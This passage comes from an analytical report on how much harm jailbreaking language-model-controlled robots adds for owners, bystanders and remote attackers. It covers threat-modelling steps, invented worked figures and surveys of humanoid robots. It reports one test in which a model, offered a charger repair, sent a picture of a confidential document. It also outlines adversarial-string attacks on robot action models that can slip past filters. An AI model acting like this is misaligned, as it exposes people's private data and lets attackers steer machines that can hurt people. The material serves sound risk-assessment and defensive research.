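The findings of the three studies apply to products to different degrees. Those on false alarms probably apply best, at least to robots that pass speech from an open microphone to a language model, because any robot can stop and its makers want it to heed warnings. The sign experiments give good reason to expect that other planners that read text will sometimes mistake it for instructions, but their success rates were measured on two older models in systems that the researchers set up themselves. DARKNAVY attacked a robot that people can buy, so its result already applies to a product, but it is unclear whether the speaker needed anything that only an owner would have.

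A simple test would settle that last point. Someone could leave a G1 on its factory settings, put the phone and the remote in another room, and have a person whose voice the robot has never heard say the wake phrase and give it orders. If it walked or waved when asked, bystanders would have some control over it without a jailbreak. The tester could then ask for something the model normally refuses, to measure how much more control a jailbreak gives a stranger.

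## How to measure what a jailbreak adds

A stranger who talks a robot into something it should refuse may do no more harm than they could have done by hand. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a method for making this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know how much misuse open-weight models would add to what people could already do with closed models or with older technology such as web search. They based the method on threat modelling in computer security, so it transfers easily to robots.

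### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Take a warehouse worker who may give a robot spoken orders but has no remote control, and who wants pictures of a room he is not allowed to enter. Kapoor and colleagues' steps would apply to him as follows:

1. Identify the threat. This means stating who the attacker is, what resources he has and how the misuse would happen, as the description of the worker does.
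2. Estimate the existing risk. Without the robot's language model, the worker could borrow a key or wait until somebody left the door open.
3. List the existing defences. The room may have a lock and a camera, and the employer can dismiss him if he is caught.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The relevant evidence is how much more often workers like him would get the pictures if they could jailbreak the robot.
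5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new route. If the employer blocked the room in the robot's navigation software, the robot would stay out whatever the model planned.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, the analysis might assume that the robot can get through the door and that nobody checks the pictures it takes.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of AI misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six were not enough by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk, not that the analyses were wrong.

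They also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases themselves. They judged it low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. For sexual images of people made without their consent, they judged it considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but the new models let people without editing skills make them of a particular person.

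The second result matters for the argument that jailbreaking adds little risk because an owner already has a joystick. An older tool such as a joystick keeps the marginal risk low only if the people in question have it and can use it.

### A sum over types of attacker

Kapoor and colleagues give no formula, but one way to write the comparison is as a sum over types of attacker:

M = Σᵢ Nᵢ × (pᵢ − bᵢ) × Sᵢ

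M is the marginal risk. For each type of attacker i, N is the number of people who would want to do a particular harm in a year, p is the chance that one of them succeeds when a jailbreak is possible, b is the same chance without one, and S is the severity of the harm. If the jailbreak also makes the harm worse, p and b need separate values of S.

The following example uses invented numbers for a hypothetical humanoid robot that works in shops and lobbies and listens through its own microphones. In one year, 20 owners, 5 remote attackers with root access and 200 bystanders want to use one of these robots to injure somebody. An injury that needs hospital treatment has a severity of 1, and an injury twice as bad has a severity of 2.

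| Attacker | Number | Severity | Chance with no language model | Chance if refusals hold | Chance if a jailbreak works | Harm added by the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with a joystick | 20 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 51% | 0.4 |
| Remote attacker with root access | 5 | 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Bystander | 200 | 1 | 1% | 3% | 8% | 10 |

The last column compares a robot that people can jailbreak with one whose refusals hold. For bystanders, the calculation is 200 × (0.08 − 0.03) × 1 = 10.

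The owner's figure is close to zero because the owner can already do almost everything with the joystick that the jailbroken model could do. The extra percentage point comes from a few owners who would not have bothered to drive the robot themselves. The remote attacker gains nothing, since root access lets them send commands straight to the movement software. Bystanders have no other way to command the robot, so a jailbreak raises their chance of success from a low level.

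A robot can be dangerous even when the marginal risk from a jailbreak is small. In this example, owners cause 20.4 units of harm in total and bystanders cause 16, but the jailbreak adds only 0.4 of the owners' units. An official who wanted to prevent as many injuries as possible might start with the owners, but better refusals would hardly reduce the harm they cause.

The result for bystanders also depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 10 of them wanted to injure anyone, the jailbreak would add 0.5 units instead of 10. If the robot took spoken orders only through its owner's phone, the jailbreak would add almost nothing. The studies of speech and signs help show whether bystanders can command a robot, but nobody has measured how many would want to use one to hurt someone.

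### Choosing the baseline

In the same example, if the baseline is a robot with no language model, the bystanders' figure rises from 10 to 14. The extra 4 units are harm that the model lets bystanders do with ordinary orders that no developer would train it to refuse. The other 10 come from the failure of its refusals.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A manufacturer deciding whether to add a voice assistant should compare the robot with one that has no language model. An engineer deciding how much to spend on refusal training should compare the robot with one whose refusals hold, since refusal training would not reduce the other 4 units.

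Researchers face a similar choice of baseline when they assess open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises the options as closed models and earlier technologies. A robot with no language model corresponds to the earlier technologies, and one whose refusals hold corresponds roughly to a closed model. That robot is hypothetical, because no one has shown that any robot's refusals always hold.

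Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines but warn against assuming that the more restricted option is safe. The RoboPAIR results show why. That paper's "baseline" was a direct request, not another way of controlling the robot. The automated attack had 32 more successes on the Go2 than direct requests did, but only one more than plain restatements, which anyone could try.

People who disagree about jailbroken robots are often using different baselines, so both sides can be right about their own comparison. Perlo and colleagues repeatedly compare robots with AI systems that have no body, and the ability to hit someone is clearly new compared with those systems. Sceptics compare a jailbroken robot dog with the same dog under remote control, a comparison that Perlo and colleagues don't make in their discussion of malicious harm.

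Fixing another flaw can also increase the harm a jailbreak adds, even as total harm falls. Suppose the 200 people in the example could also take over the robot with a phone app that exploited a Bluetooth flaw. Their chance of causing an injury might then be 8% without a jailbreak and 9% with one, so the jailbreak would add only 2 units. If the manufacturer fixed the Bluetooth flaw, the total harm these people cause would fall from 18 units to 16, but the amount due to the jailbreak would rise from 2 to 10. Marginal risk is therefore useful for judging what one flaw contributes, but it is a poor target for a manufacturer to minimise.

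The comparison also goes out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a baseline measured when a model is released doesn't establish how much harm the model could do later. It gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of how better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is still easy to jailbreak. It also reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Comparisons for robots can go out of date too, because a manufacturer can connect a stronger language model to a robot that customers bought years earlier.

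### Whether a language model reduces the skill needed

The owner's gain of one percentage point in the example is an assumption. It would be larger if a language model let an owner do things that are hard with a joystick. A model might reduce the skill or attention an attack needs, let one person use several robots, keep a robot operating without a live link, or make use of a robot that is already where the victim is. An owner who can connect a compliant model would get these advantages without a jailbreak.

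The best evidence on skill comes from *Project Fetch* (2025), an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

The teams began by driving the dog with the manufacturer's controller. Anthropic did not expect Claude to help with this step and included it only to let the teams get used to the robot. Next, the teams had to connect their own computers to the dog, get data from its camera and laser scanner, and write a program to steer it. Finally, they tried to make the dog find and fetch the ball by itself.

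The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. The biggest difference was in connecting to the robot dog, where misleading information online led the team without Claude to give up on the easiest method. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, and the gap might have been larger without it. But once connected to the camera, the team without Claude wrote its steering program faster than the other team, though the program was harder to use. Neither team's dog fetched the ball by itself.

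These results come from two teams on one day. The participants also used Claude every day at work, and Anthropic thinks the difference would probably be smaller among people less familiar with AI.

Anthropic later repeated part of the experiment without the human teams, giving the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7 (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch*). A researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The table shows the total time for the four programming tasks that both human teams had completed.

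| Who did the work | Time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

In less than a year, the help available to a novice went from halving the work to doing nearly all of it. But Opus 4.7 still could not make the dog fetch the ball. It could get the dog to walk behind the ball and knock it, but could not control where the ball went. People using the manufacturer's controller had managed this after some practice.

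Both studies therefore found a large gain in programming a robot and none in driving one. An owner can ram a door just by driving the robot into it. The gain matters more for harm that needs a program, such as making a robot patrol a building and look for someone, but even then the owner may be able to get the program without a jailbreak by leaving the purpose out of the request.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that how well a model controls a robot depends heavily on what the model is connected to. The study tested twelve models from several companies on simulated robots and tried some on a real Go2. When the models had to control individual joints, none could get a simulated G1 to stand up from a collapsed position. When they moved a robot arm's gripper directly, they completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did much better when they could give simple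 commands to software that already handled walking or grasping.

An owner driving with a joystick relies on the same kind of walking software, so the language model has no advantage there. A language model can even make a good controller worse. On 40 standard kitchen tasks, a VLA did better alone than when any of the language models supervised it. On three new tasks that the VLA could not do alone, the strongest language models helped a little.

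### Attention and the number of robots

Controlling a robot with a joystick takes constant attention. A model that could work unsupervised would let an attacker leave the area or start another robot, but this is only useful if the model does the job well enough.

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human drivers in *Butter-Bench*. They gave six models control of a small wheeled robot and asked them to deliver butter to someone in an office. This involved finding the right package, noticing that the recipient had moved, waiting until they had taken the butter, and planning a route. Each model tried each of six tasks five times. Three people teleoperated the robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

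The people completed 95% of the tasks on average, compared with 40% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the models ever detected that the recipient had moved, while the people always did. The models were faster when they succeeded, but Sharrock and colleagues had designed the tools to be easy for models rather than people.

An attacker with a single robot and time to drive it would therefore do better without the model. With more robots, the model could produce more successes than a person driving one. If each robot the model controlled had a 40% chance of success, two would average 0.8 successes, compared with 0.95 for the person, and three would average 1.2. This assumes the robots work independently and that one failure doesn't alert anyone to the others. The models in the test are about a year old, and newer ones may need fewer robots to match a person.

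Berman and colleagues' trials on the real Go2 suggest that supervision was still necessary in 2026. They asked several models to take the dog once around an office corridor, and every model failed, usually because it missed a turning or lost track of where it was. In another test, a model saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the reflection until someone stopped the dog. Another time, the dog caught its leg in a rubbish bin and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

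These failures are only partly reassuring. A robot that can't find the right desk is little use to a spy, but one that runs into a glass door might still suit someone who wants to cause damage. Tests of useful work are probably a better measure of a model's ability to harm a chosen person than of its ability to break things at random.

There is little direct evidence on how many robots one attacker could control. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) deals with a related danger, the spread of unsafe actions through a team of robots after an attacker compromises one. This could let one jailbreak affect several robots, but only if they already work as a team. An attacker needs access to each robot if they work separately. An employee who can send requests to a whole fleet has that access, unlike a bystander in a shop.

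### Acting without a live link

A remote driver loses control of a robot when the connection fails, and investigators may be able to trace the connection. A robot that could carry out an order by itself would avoid both problems. An attacker could give the order and be somewhere else when the harm happened.

Many language models don't offer this advantage, because they run on a company's servers and need their own connection. They are also slow. In Berman and colleagues' tests, a model typically took 5 to 15 seconds to respond to one or two pictures, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 usually took 15 to 60 seconds with a high reasoning setting. Even in 5 to 15 seconds, someone walking at one metre per second would cover 5 to 15 metres. A model this slow could send a robot to a room but not, by itself, make it follow somebody through a crowd.

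Smaller models could reduce the delay. Sharrock and colleagues note that robotics companies use models much smaller than the leading ones for planning, and give the example of the company Figure, whose system uses a model with seven billion parameters. A robot could carry a computer able to run a model of that size. But such a model may not plan well enough to be useful to an attacker, since much larger models did badly in *Butter-Bench*.

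An attacker who can program the robot could also write the instructions in advance. A timer and a stored route can move a robot across a building at midnight without a language model. Unlike a stored route, a language model might cope with a closed door or a person in the way, but the corridor tests suggest that it often wouldn't.

### Using a robot that is already there

An outsider who wants to spy on an office could bring a drone, but it would have to get past the front door and would probably attract attention. A robot that works in the office already has cameras inside the building, and staff are used to seeing it near their desks.

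Sharrock and colleagues tested something close to this. They left a laptop open at an empty desk, showing a document about planned layoffs that was clearly marked as confidential. They let the robot's battery run low, made the model believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of the screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent one, although the researchers think it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 was more cautious.

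The request reached the robot through the office messaging system, so it could have come from an employee working at home, who would have no other way to see the desk. Even a model that usually gets lost could help that person, because the alternative is having no robot.

This is why the evidence on capability means different things for different attackers. For an owner, the relevant comparison in *Butter-Bench* is the model's 40% against 95%, so the model does worse. For a bystander or an employee who can only talk to the robot, the comparison is 40% against whatever they could do without the robot, which may be nothing if they can't enter the room.

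### Why attack success rates do not answer the question

Researchers still compare most attacks on robots by their success rates. For example, Li and colleagues report that Shawshank, a benchmark in which cues in the robot's surroundings induce the harmful behaviour, achieved a success rate 2.5 times that of BadRobot. This comparison shows which attack works better on a model, but not whether either lets anyone do more harm than before.

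Robey and colleagues define the attack success rate as the number of successful jailbreaks divided by the number attempted. It is therefore only one of the numbers needed to estimate the change in the chance of harm:

p − b = t × a × h × (1 − r)

Here t is the chance that the attacker can and does try the jailbreak, a is the attack success rate, h is the chance that the robot's compliance leads to the harm, and r is the chance that an attacker who caused the harm through the jailbreak would have caused the same harm without it. The invented figures below give the changes used in the earlier example.

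| Attacker | t | a | h | r | Change in the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 50% | 100% | 40% | 95% | 1 percentage point |
| Bystander | 25% | 100% | 25% | 20% | 5 percentage points |

The attack success rate is 100% for both the owner and the bystander, but the jailbreak raises the bystander's chance of causing harm five times as much as the owner's. The owner is more likely to try the jailbreak and to do damage with it, but would nearly always have done the same damage with the joystick.

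A stranger may also succeed less often than a published success rate suggests. Robey and colleagues refined RoboPAIR's requests on a computer before speaking to the Go2, so a single success could follow several refusals that the robot's owner would never hear. Someone in a hotel lobby might get only two tries before a receptionist came over.

Success rates also don't show how much the language model contributed. In one test on the Go2, Robey and colleagues chose the robot's functions themselves and read out the code for them, and all 35 attempts succeeded. They had already worked out how to combine the functions, so the model added little planning. An owner with the SDK could have run similar commands without the model.

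### An experiment that would measure the difference

A better experiment would combine the random assignment of *Project Fetch* with the shared robot and tools of *Butter-Bench*. Neither study was designed to measure whether a jailbreak helps someone do harm.

Experimenters could give each participant the access of either an owner or a bystander and ask them to do a harmless task that stands in for real damage, such as knocking over a cardboard figure, photographing a dummy document in a room they can't enter, or blocking a door. Participants could use any available means, including their hands, and those with an owner's access would also have the robot's remote control.

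Each participant would get one of three versions of the robot, again at random: one with no language model, one with an ordinary model, and one with a model that can't be jailbroken. Since no such model exists, a hidden person could read each plan and block the harmful ones. The difference between the ordinary model and the blocked one would estimate what a jailbreak adds, and the difference between the blocked model and no model would estimate the effect of adding a language model.

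Besides whether each attempt succeeds, the experimenters should record how long each participant spends watching the robot, which would test the argument about attention. Giving some participants three robots would test the argument about numbers. Staff who don't know which version they are seeing could report anything suspicious, which would show whether talking to a robot is less noticeable than carrying out the act in person.

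The study could be small if the jailbreak had a large effect. If a working jailbreak raised the bystanders' success rate from 10% to 50%, about 20 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Having the same chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 8% would take more than 300 people in each group. Testing owners might take even more people, because the expected difference for them is so small.

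Such an experiment would estimate p − b for people who have decided to try. Estimating severity would need separate tests with crash dummies or force sensors. The number of attackers is harder to estimate, because we can't infer how many strangers would want to injure someone from people who volunteer to knock over a cardboard figure. The best source would be incident records that include who gave the robot its orders and how.

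## Whether consumer robots and humanoids change the risk

Most experiments on jailbroken robots have used robot dogs, small wheeled machines and laboratory arms, which can do only limited damage. Perlo and colleagues may be right that total harm will grow as robots improve and spread, but jailbreaking adds to the risk only if it lets people do more harm than they could by other means.

Humanoids and home robots could change that comparison in three ways. Hands let a robot use tools, so it can do more kinds of harm. Controlling robot hands remotely takes more equipment and skill than steering a robot dog, so an owner has more to gain from a model that can control them. And some home robots don't let their owners program them or replace the model with a more compliant one.

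### Humanoids on sale in late 2026

Humanoids are still rare. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). About 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). By comparison, about five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025.

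Few of these humanoids do housework. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and shows | 33.6% |
| Data production and research | 27% |
| Guiding people in public spaces | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted only about 19,100 humanoids in the same six months and put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint's figures also add up to about 70% if "commercial" includes entertainment, so the two firms may be describing much the same market.

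Robots that deal with the public accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. IT之家 reports that the Chinese company Agibot, the largest supplier, expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. UBTech sells lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions, and a pharmacy project by Galbot and the delivery company Meituan has moved from trials to daily use. Bystanders can get close to these robots, but it is unclear how many accept open-ended spoken orders, and there is little for a stranger to jailbreak in a guide robot that recites a script.

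The Unitree G1 has sold more than any other humanoid, with about 7,000 shipped. Its buyers mostly order small numbers for entertainment and research. The G1 that DARKNAVY attacked in 2025 cost around $14,200. Owners can drive a G1 by remote control or talk to it, and those with the EDU version can program it. Unitree's smaller R1, announced in July 2025 at $5,900, weighs about 25 kilograms and also responds to speech. A lower price lets more people buy robots, but doesn't by itself make a jailbreak more useful to them.

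NEO, from 1X, is the clearest example of a humanoid for the home. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and weighs 30 kilograms. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that 1X began production at a factory in California in April 2026 and gave its own employees priority for the first robots. Some American customers were due to receive theirs by the end of the year, and customers in other countries will wait until at least 2027.

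Figure, another Californian company, has tested its robots in factories and homes. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, a Figure 02 spent about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in 2025, placing sheet-metal parts for welding. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions, which would also make it harder for a bystander to approach the robot.

Tesla's Optimus is further from the market. Elon Musk expects the first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). These customers will be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work.

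### What hands and tools add

A robot dog can block a doorway, film a room or knock something over. In the MuTRAP demonstration, a robot with a simple gripper cut at a toy hand with a toy knife. A robot with better hands could use many more household objects. It could turn on a stove, unlock a door from the inside, or move pills from one bottle to another.

The risk also depends on how strong the robot is. The basic G1 can carry about two kilograms, less than the weight of a full kettle. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a payload of 18 pounds (8 kilograms) for the robot's arm and a carrying capacity of 55 pounds (25 kilograms). *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's newer hands can sense touch and control their grip. These features should help NEO hold a glass without breaking it, and they would be just as useful for handling a bottle of bleach.

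NEO has a soft body, and its drive system moves the joints through tendons. 1X gives it a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. Engineers calculate this measure from the acceleration of a dummy's head in a collision:

HIC = max [(t₂ − t₁) × ā²·⁵]

Here t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of a short interval in seconds, ā is the head's average acceleration over that interval in multiples of gravity, and the maximum is over all intervals up to a set length. American car crash tests allow a score of up to 700 for an average-sized male dummy. A score below 250 is therefore reassuring about a bump, although 1X doesn't specify the collision it measured. But the score doesn't cover burns, cuts or poisoning, and soft arms make little difference if the robot is holding a knife.

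Other humanoids may hit much harder. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025 after it dismissed him. He alleges that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance, that his allegations were false, and that it would discredit them in court.

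These are one side's allegations in an employment dispute, and they concern the robots' strength rather than jailbreaks. If they are true, an owner, an intruder or a software fault could cause the same injury without a jailbreak.

Humanoids are also dangerous because they can be heavy and can fall on someone if they lose power, whereas a wheeled robot is usually safe once it stops. Popular Science reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms), and that the German company Neura Robotics is reportedly designing its robots to fold up if they lose their balance.

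A guest standing in a kitchen can turn on the stove without a robot, so a robot with hands adds more risk when the person who gave the order is somewhere else. NEO's owner can schedule chores by voice. If the robot took such orders from anyone, a guest might ask it in the afternoon to do something harmful at midnight, after the guest had gone home. The guest wouldn't need a key to the house or have to write a program.

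### Driving a robot's hands from a distance

An owner can steer a robot dog with two joysticks because its software controls the legs. Controlling hands is harder to simplify. NEO's specifications list 75 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), 44 of them in the hands, and people who drive it wear a virtual-reality headset.

Even then, the work can be slow. SMARTmania reports that in one of the first press trials, a person with a headset controlled NEO's every movement, and the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

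This weakens the argument that an owner can drive the robot instead of jailbreaking it. The argument still works for ramming a door or blocking a corridor, but less well for opening a childproof bottle, which an untrained owner might fail to do even with a headset. A model that could open the bottle unaided would add to what that owner could do with the robot.

How much harm a jailbreak adds depends on how well the model performs compared with that owner. Suppose an owner with a headset would succeed in 30% of attempts at some harmful task. If a jailbroken model succeeded in 20%, it would only save the owner time and let them be elsewhere during the attempt. If it succeeded in 60%, the jailbreak would double the owner's chance of success. These figures are invented because no published experiment compares untrained owners with a home robot's own model on the same tasks.

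Company staff can also drive some robots. Through 1X's Expert Mode, the owner of a NEO robot can book an employee in the United States to do a chore the robot doesn't know how to do. The employee sees through the robot's cameras and controls its body, but can't connect until the owner has scheduled the session and let them in by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is driving it.

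An owner who wanted help with something harmful would have to get the request past this employee. Jailbreaks that work on language models, such as role play, would probably fail on a person. The owner might still succeed by not mentioning the purpose. This is more likely because 1X promises to blur people in the employee's view to protect privacy, which could make it harder for the employee to notice that a movement would hurt someone.

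An intruder who broke into the service might also be able to control robots in many homes, with no language model involved, and employees could misuse what they see. According to SMARTmania, development models of iRobot's Roomba vacuums photographed testers' homes in 2020, and contract workers shared some of the pictures online, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to data collection, but not to having the pictures shared online. A connected home robot therefore already carries some risk of spying, even without a jailbreak.

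### Home robots that owners cannot program

1X says an owner can command NEO by talking to it, using an app, or driving it with the app and a headset. The company mentions no developer interface on its product page. The owner of a G1 EDU can connect an open-weight model that seldom refuses requests, but an owner who can't program NEO can't do this. If NEO's own model refuses a request, the owner can drive the robot by hand, try to persuade a member of 1X's staff, or attempt a jailbreak.

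A jailbreak is therefore more useful to NEO's owner than to the owner of a programmable robot, but the headset reduces the difference. 1X says owners can drive NEO from anywhere in the world, so they don't need the model's help to act from a distance. They would need it to have NEO do a long task without their attention, or act while they have an alibi.

Some limits may not depend on the language model. SMARTmania reports that 1X blocks all cooking on the first NEO robots. A jailbreak might remove this block if it is an instruction to the language model, but if it is in the software that controls the robot's skills, the robot would not cook even if the jailbreak worked on the model. Owners can also mark rooms that NEO must not enter, and it stays out of them even when working alone.

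Guests could gain more than owners from jailbreaking a robot like this. According to 1X, people can use all of NEO's features by voice, without a device, so a guest may not need the owner's phone. 1X doesn't say whether NEO checks who is speaking. If it doesn't, a babysitter or a visiting child would have nearly the same spoken control as the owner, but none of the owner's other controls.

The market isn't moving entirely towards closed robots. Booster Robotics, which entered the world's top five suppliers in the third quarter of 2026, sells low-priced, programmable robots to developers and schools. Because these buyers can write their own code, the risk added by owners jailbreaking their robots may stay low in laboratories while it rises in homes, even if the robots in both places use equally capable models.

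### Jailbreaking a model that has no refusals

1X's NEO has a language model for conversation and a separate model, Redwood, for chores, much like the planner and VLA in Google's robots. The language model can refuse only requests that pass through it. NEO also takes chores from a list in its app, and 1X doesn't say whether the language model checks that list.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) trained only on demonstrations doesn't need to be jailbroken, because its training includes no examples of refusing a request. If it has learned to pour from a jug into a bowl, a person can simply ask it to pour onto a laptop. The attempt may still fail because the model lacks the skill.

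A jailbreak adds no harm if the robot's language model already complies with harmful requests. Such a robot could still be more dangerous than one that refuses most of them, but any harm that follows would come from adding the model to the robot.

Researchers also use "jailbreak" for something different on a VLA, namely text that makes the robot perform a movement the attacker has chosen, whatever the text appears to mean. Jones and colleagues (2025) adapted methods for attacking chatbots to do this. Li and colleagues write the attacker's problem as follows:

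δ* = arg min E[L(π(o, p ⊕ δ), u)]

The attacker adds a string of text, δ, to an ordinary instruction, p. The model π then predicts an action from the camera images and other sensor readings, o. L measures how far that action is from the one the attacker wants, u, and E averages this over many observations. The attacker looks for the string that minimizes this average. Text consists of separate tokens and can't be adjusted gradually, so the attacker estimates which replacement tokens would bring the action closer to the target and tries those.

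Jones and colleagues needed to add the string only once, at the start of a task, to gain access to the full range of movement commands. The string doesn't have to mention anything harmful, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests could easily miss it.

But being able to produce any single movement doesn't mean being able to carry out a plan. One command may move the robot's hand by only a centimetre, so pouring boiling water on someone would take a long series of commands, each adjusted to where the kettle and the person were. Making the arm keep moving in one direction is a much cruder kind of control, and could knock over a glass or jam the arm against a wall.

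The attack also requires access that few strangers have. Li and colleagues' search uses the model's internal weights, which anyone can download if the model is open but not if a company keeps them private. A bystander would have to say the string aloud, and a speech recogniser would probably garble it unless it was made of ordinary words. The attack would be most useful to a customer who can send typed orders to somebody else's robot but has no other control over it.

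Training a VLA to refuse in words might not solve the problem. Li and colleagues argue that a model can be almost certain to output a refusal while it also gives dangerous actions enough probability to trigger them:

P(refusal | o, p) ≈ 1, while Σ P(a | o, p) > γ

The sum is over the dangerous actions a, and γ is the level at which the robot acts. Li and colleagues base this on BadRobot, but the planners in that study output sentences and lists of actions rather than motor commands. A VLA that both talks and moves could plausibly have the same gap, but BadRobot's results don't establish that it does.

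### How far today's machines limit the harm

Current humanoids are unreliable at the kind of work that would make a jailbreak most useful. In September 2026, Figure published results from trials in 30 homes that were new to its robots. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Market Business News reports that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

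The 56% success rate is the company's own figure, and an attacker could not count on a robot that fails almost half the time. If success on one task didn't affect the next, the robot would complete two in a row only about 31% of the time. But the rate rose from 9% to 56% because the training data changed, so performance could improve quickly without new hardware.

A model that 1X introduced for NEO in January 2026 first generates a short video of how a task should look and then turns the video into movements. It takes 12 seconds to plan five seconds of movement. If NEO had to stop and plan each time, a minute of movement would take almost three and a half minutes. SMARTmania also reports that the model has trouble pouring, so NEO might be unable to pour from the kettle in Barez's example.

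Optimus has similar problems. According to Lambert, Musk told investors that Tesla still had to improve the robot's AI, mechanical design and reliability, and make sure it would not wear out after a month's use. Musk agreed with one of his engineers that the hands were the main difficulty, because the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks, because it has no large fleet of robots gathering data as its cars do.

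These limits protect people less from acts that can cause harm even when done badly. A robot that folds a towel badly has only failed at the task, but one that turns a stove knob to the wrong setting could still start a fire.

Battery life gives even less protection. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that NEO runs for about four hours on a charge. The robot can also plug itself in. At its stated walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, it could walk about 20 kilometres in four hours. A short battery life makes it harder to patrol a building all night, but most of the harmful acts in the experiments would take only minutes.

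The small number of robots is a better reason to think the present risk is low, though the number may not stay small. Smart Analytics Global forecasts about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million by 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year. 1X wants to raise its factory's capacity from an initial 10,000 robots a year to 100,000 by the end of 2027. Tesla is installing a line for a million robots a year, which at full capacity would make more humanoids in a week than the whole industry shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

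Companies may make and sell fewer robots than their factories are designed to build. Customers reserved the first year's supply of NEO with refundable $200 deposits, and Musk expects Tesla to need at least another year to reach full production. Demonstrations can also make progress look faster than it is. Barez points out that a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in under 51 minutes in 2026, compared with more than two and a half hours the year before, but it followed a mapped route in its own lane with a support crew behind it.

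### Changes that would raise the marginal risk

The claim that the risk is small now and will grow is plausible, but sales figures alone aren't enough to test it. A million humanoids behind factory barriers might add less risk than a thousand that take orders from park visitors. The table lists changes that researchers or manufacturers could measure.

| What to measure | Late 2026 | What would raise the marginal risk |
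|---|---|---|
| Tasks a robot completes alone in an unfamiliar home | 56% in Figure's own trials | Robots do better alone than untrained owners do with a headset |
| Planning time | 12 seconds for 5 seconds of movement with NEO's newer model | Robots can respond to people as they move |
| Humanoids guiding people in public spaces | About 4,200 shipped in the first half of the year | More of them take open-ended orders from strangers |
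| Owners' other controls | NEO has a headset mode but no advertised developer interface | Manufacturers sell home robots with neither |
| Refusals of plainly worded harmful requests | Tests of current models conflict | Models refuse nearly all of them, but jailbreaks still work |

A jailbreak adds no harm while a model obeys plain requests. The reliable refusals in the last row could therefore reduce the total harm but raise the share due to jailbreaks. Fixing a Bluetooth flaw could have the same effect.

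The third row probably matters most in the near term. Robots in parks, shops and reception areas already meet many strangers, and Counterpoint sees most of the growth in public-facing work. But Counterpoint classifies robots by the work they do, so its data doesn't show how many accept orders from strangers. A manufacturer could help fill this gap by publishing how many of its robots respond to unregistered speakers and which actions those speakers can trigger.

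## Which safeguards stop which attacker

Each safeguard works against some attackers and does little against others, and people disagree about what a manufacturer should fix first if strangers can command its robots. Those who see jailbroken robots as a new danger want models and checks that take account of a robot's surroundings. Those who doubt that the danger is new would rather restrict who can use the robot, and researchers who study software flaws would start with security updates.

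| Safeguard | Owner | Remote attacker seeking root access | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Little effect if the owner can drive or program the robot | No effect | Some protection, until a rewording works |
| Separate check on plans | Little effect, except on robots with few other controls | No effect if the attacker can switch it off | Blocks most harmful plans in tests |
| Speaker and device authentication | No effect | Can prevent some break-ins | Can block speech, but not signs |
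| Signed software and patching | Little effect | Can prevent break-ins through known flaws | Little effect on spoken orders |
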